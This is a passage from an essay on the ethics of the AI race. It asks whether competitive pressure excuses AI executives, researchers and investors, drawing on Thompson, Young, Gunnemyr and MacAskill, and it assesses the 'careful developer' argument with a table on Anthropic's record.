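Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls "someone else would have done it" the excuse from alternative cause. Suppose that companies A, B and C would each build a dangerous system if the others didn't. A can point to B, B to C, and C to A. Thompson concludes that "if the excuse is valid, no one is responsible." He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to do the same thing, and all three companies meet that test.

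Thompson argues that how much blame someone deserves depends not only on whether they were a cause of the outcome, but also on whether they knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose their options. Aristotle gives the example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. Thompson compares the captain with regulators who may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have made them spend more on safety.

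A chief executive who can't slow the industry can still decide how long to test a model, what to promise investors and whether to lobby against new rules. A researcher has fewer options but can turn down a project, report a problem or resign. Investors' options depend on how much they invest and when. Microsoft could negotiate terms when it invested in OpenAI in 2019, but someone who bought a few Anthropic shares in 2026 could only accept the terms offered or decide not to buy.

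The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish outcomes for which nobody is responsible from cases of fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In an AI disaster, the executive might be responsible for the release date, the researcher for a training method and the investor for demanding growth. Each of these faults would seem much less serious than the disaster itself.

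Thompson's solution is to hold people responsible for an organisation's structure as well. Anyone who knows that the structure is likely to cause harm, has the power to change it and does nothing shares responsibility for the harm that follows. He would also appoint people to watch for such faults. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation. Outside evaluators who work within AI companies face the same problem.

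Thompson wrote mainly about organisations, and no chief executive controls the whole industry. But the leaders of frontier companies can't claim to be unaware of the industry's faults, since they have publicly described the race and its dangers.

### Young on harm without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked what people owe when harm results from many of them acting within accepted rules. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) is the clothing trade, which connects shoppers, shops and manufacturers to workers in dangerous factories. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that shoppers do nothing morally wrong by buying clothes, but on Young's account they share a political responsibility to work together against the injustice.

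People can have this responsibility without being to blame for the past, because it concerns what they should do next. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, identifies four things that determine how much Young expects of each person: their power over the situation, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

By these criteria, chief executives have the most to do because they have power and wealth from the race. Researchers have little power alone but a great deal when they act together. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, and they could make a similar threat over safety. Large investors benefit from the race and can influence its terms. *Who Can Say No?* describes their capital as a bet on speed that keeps the companies from slowing down. A saver whose pension fund owns AI shares benefits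 a little but has hardly any influence.

Gunnemyr argues that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. The criticism applies well to AI, since a legislator who has never worked in the industry may be able to do more about the race than an engineer inside it. But this only means that more people ought to act, and the chief executives, who both take part and have power, are still among them.

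Young's shoppers seldom know which workers their purchases might harm, and they did not design the factory. But AI developers who believe their systems could kill large numbers of people are knowingly imposing that risk on others without their consent. This may be wrong even if it is normal in the industry, so Young's account can add to ordinary blame but can't replace it.

### The careful developer at the frontier

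In a stronger version of the argument, taking part does make a difference. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company should help build it, because a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show rivals that precautions are affordable and influence the law.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, provides a philosophical basis for this argument. He imagines an altruistic engineer who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If she causes no more pollution than the person who would otherwise have taken the job, nobody is worse off and some people are better off. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

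Schindler also deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A frontier developer can't do this, because its influence depends on having models about as good as its rivals'. Such a company will therefore find it hard to meet MacAskill's condition that one should do no more harm than one's replacement. A researcher who works only on safety can meet it more easily than one who makes training faster.

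A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre objects that no job would be off limits if doing less harm than someone else were enough to justify taking it. MacAskill excludes work such as guarding a concentration camp, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do it. The post cites Hannah Arendt's observation in reply that ordinary people often do evil. MacAskill himself warns that colleagues can gradually corrupt someone who joins with good intentions, a danger that a company's leaders also face.

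Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much the company would have to lower the whole industry's hazard to make up for its presence. If leaving would delay the frontier by half a month, staying adds 0.0415 to a total hazard of about 1.386, so the company would have to lower the hazard by 3%, which seems achievable. If leaving would cut the race from three companies to two and the risk to 53%, the company would have to lower the hazard by about 45%, which is much harder to believe. The case for the careful developer therefore depends heavily on how much its presence speeds up the others.

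The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the effect has been large. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. That is hard to measure, but the careful developer's supporters haven't measured its good influence either. Several kinds of evidence would help, and Anthropic's record so far is mixed:

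| Evidence for the careful developer | Evidence against | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy its costly precautions | They copy only cheap ones | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's, but all were voluntary |
| It keeps promises that become expensive | It drops them | It kept two limits on military use and withdrew its promise to pause |
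| It avoids speeding up rivals | Its models and fundraising make them hurry | It held Claude back in 2022, then told investors that the leaders would soon be out of reach |
| It uses a clear lead to slow down | It uses the lead to get further ahead | It has not yet had a lead clear enough for a fair test |

Rivals that adopted safety policies after Anthropic might have done so anyway. Replaceability reduces the credit for good influence as well as the blame for harm. MacAskill makes this point about a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week in a job where a replacement would have saved nine, so that taking the job saves only one more life a week. A developer that disregards the danger it adds because others would have added it can't also take full credit for every precaution that others adopt.

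Supporters of the argument can also easily defend it against any evidence. They can say that a careful developer has to stay to set an example when rivals are careless, and that its example must be working when rivals are careful. A company that believes the argument should state in advance what would persuade it to leave. For instance, it could promise to stop building more capable models if rivals had adopted none of its expensive precautions after two years.

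### Excused, less to blame, or responsible for something else

Pressure from rivals comes closest to excusing people whom others would replace completely, such as Glover's scientist with a family to feed, or a small shareholder in Anthropic, whose shares someone else would have bought at almost the same price. A company could use this excuse if it were certain that a rival would release the same system on the same day with the same precautions, but companies rarely know that. 80,000 Hours notes that, on most non-consequentialist theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman was about to shoot them. Anyone who agrees would reject the company's excuse even if the company were certain.

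That pressure reduces blame is easier to show. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm deserves less blame than one who does it for fun. Likewise, a developer that hurries because its rivals are careless deserves less blame than a monopolist who takes the same risk for glory. But this applies only to the haste needed to keep up. The captain also has less of an excuse if he ignored the forecast, and AI developers helped create the pressure they face when they founded rival companies and told investors that the winner would be impossible to catch.

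The best case for redirecting responsibility starts from the leaders' own statements. If they would slow down together but not alone, the most useful thing they can do is make a joint slowdown possible, and few others are as well placed to do it. Some first steps require little sacrifice. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies disclose how they govern themselves, which would not reveal what their models can do or require anyone to slow down. Other steps require more, such as paying for independent verification or supporting a law that would take away the company's own lead.

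Calling for rules can become another excuse, because a company can do so while racing as hard as ever. A chief executive who works for a common rule is still responsible for the danger the company adds in the meantime. Structural pressure reduces the blame that chief executives deserve for keeping pace, but it also gives them a duty to change the conditions that they say force them to race. Researchers and large investors have a smaller duty of the same kind, which they can best carry out together. A small shareholder has hardly more responsibility than any other citizen.
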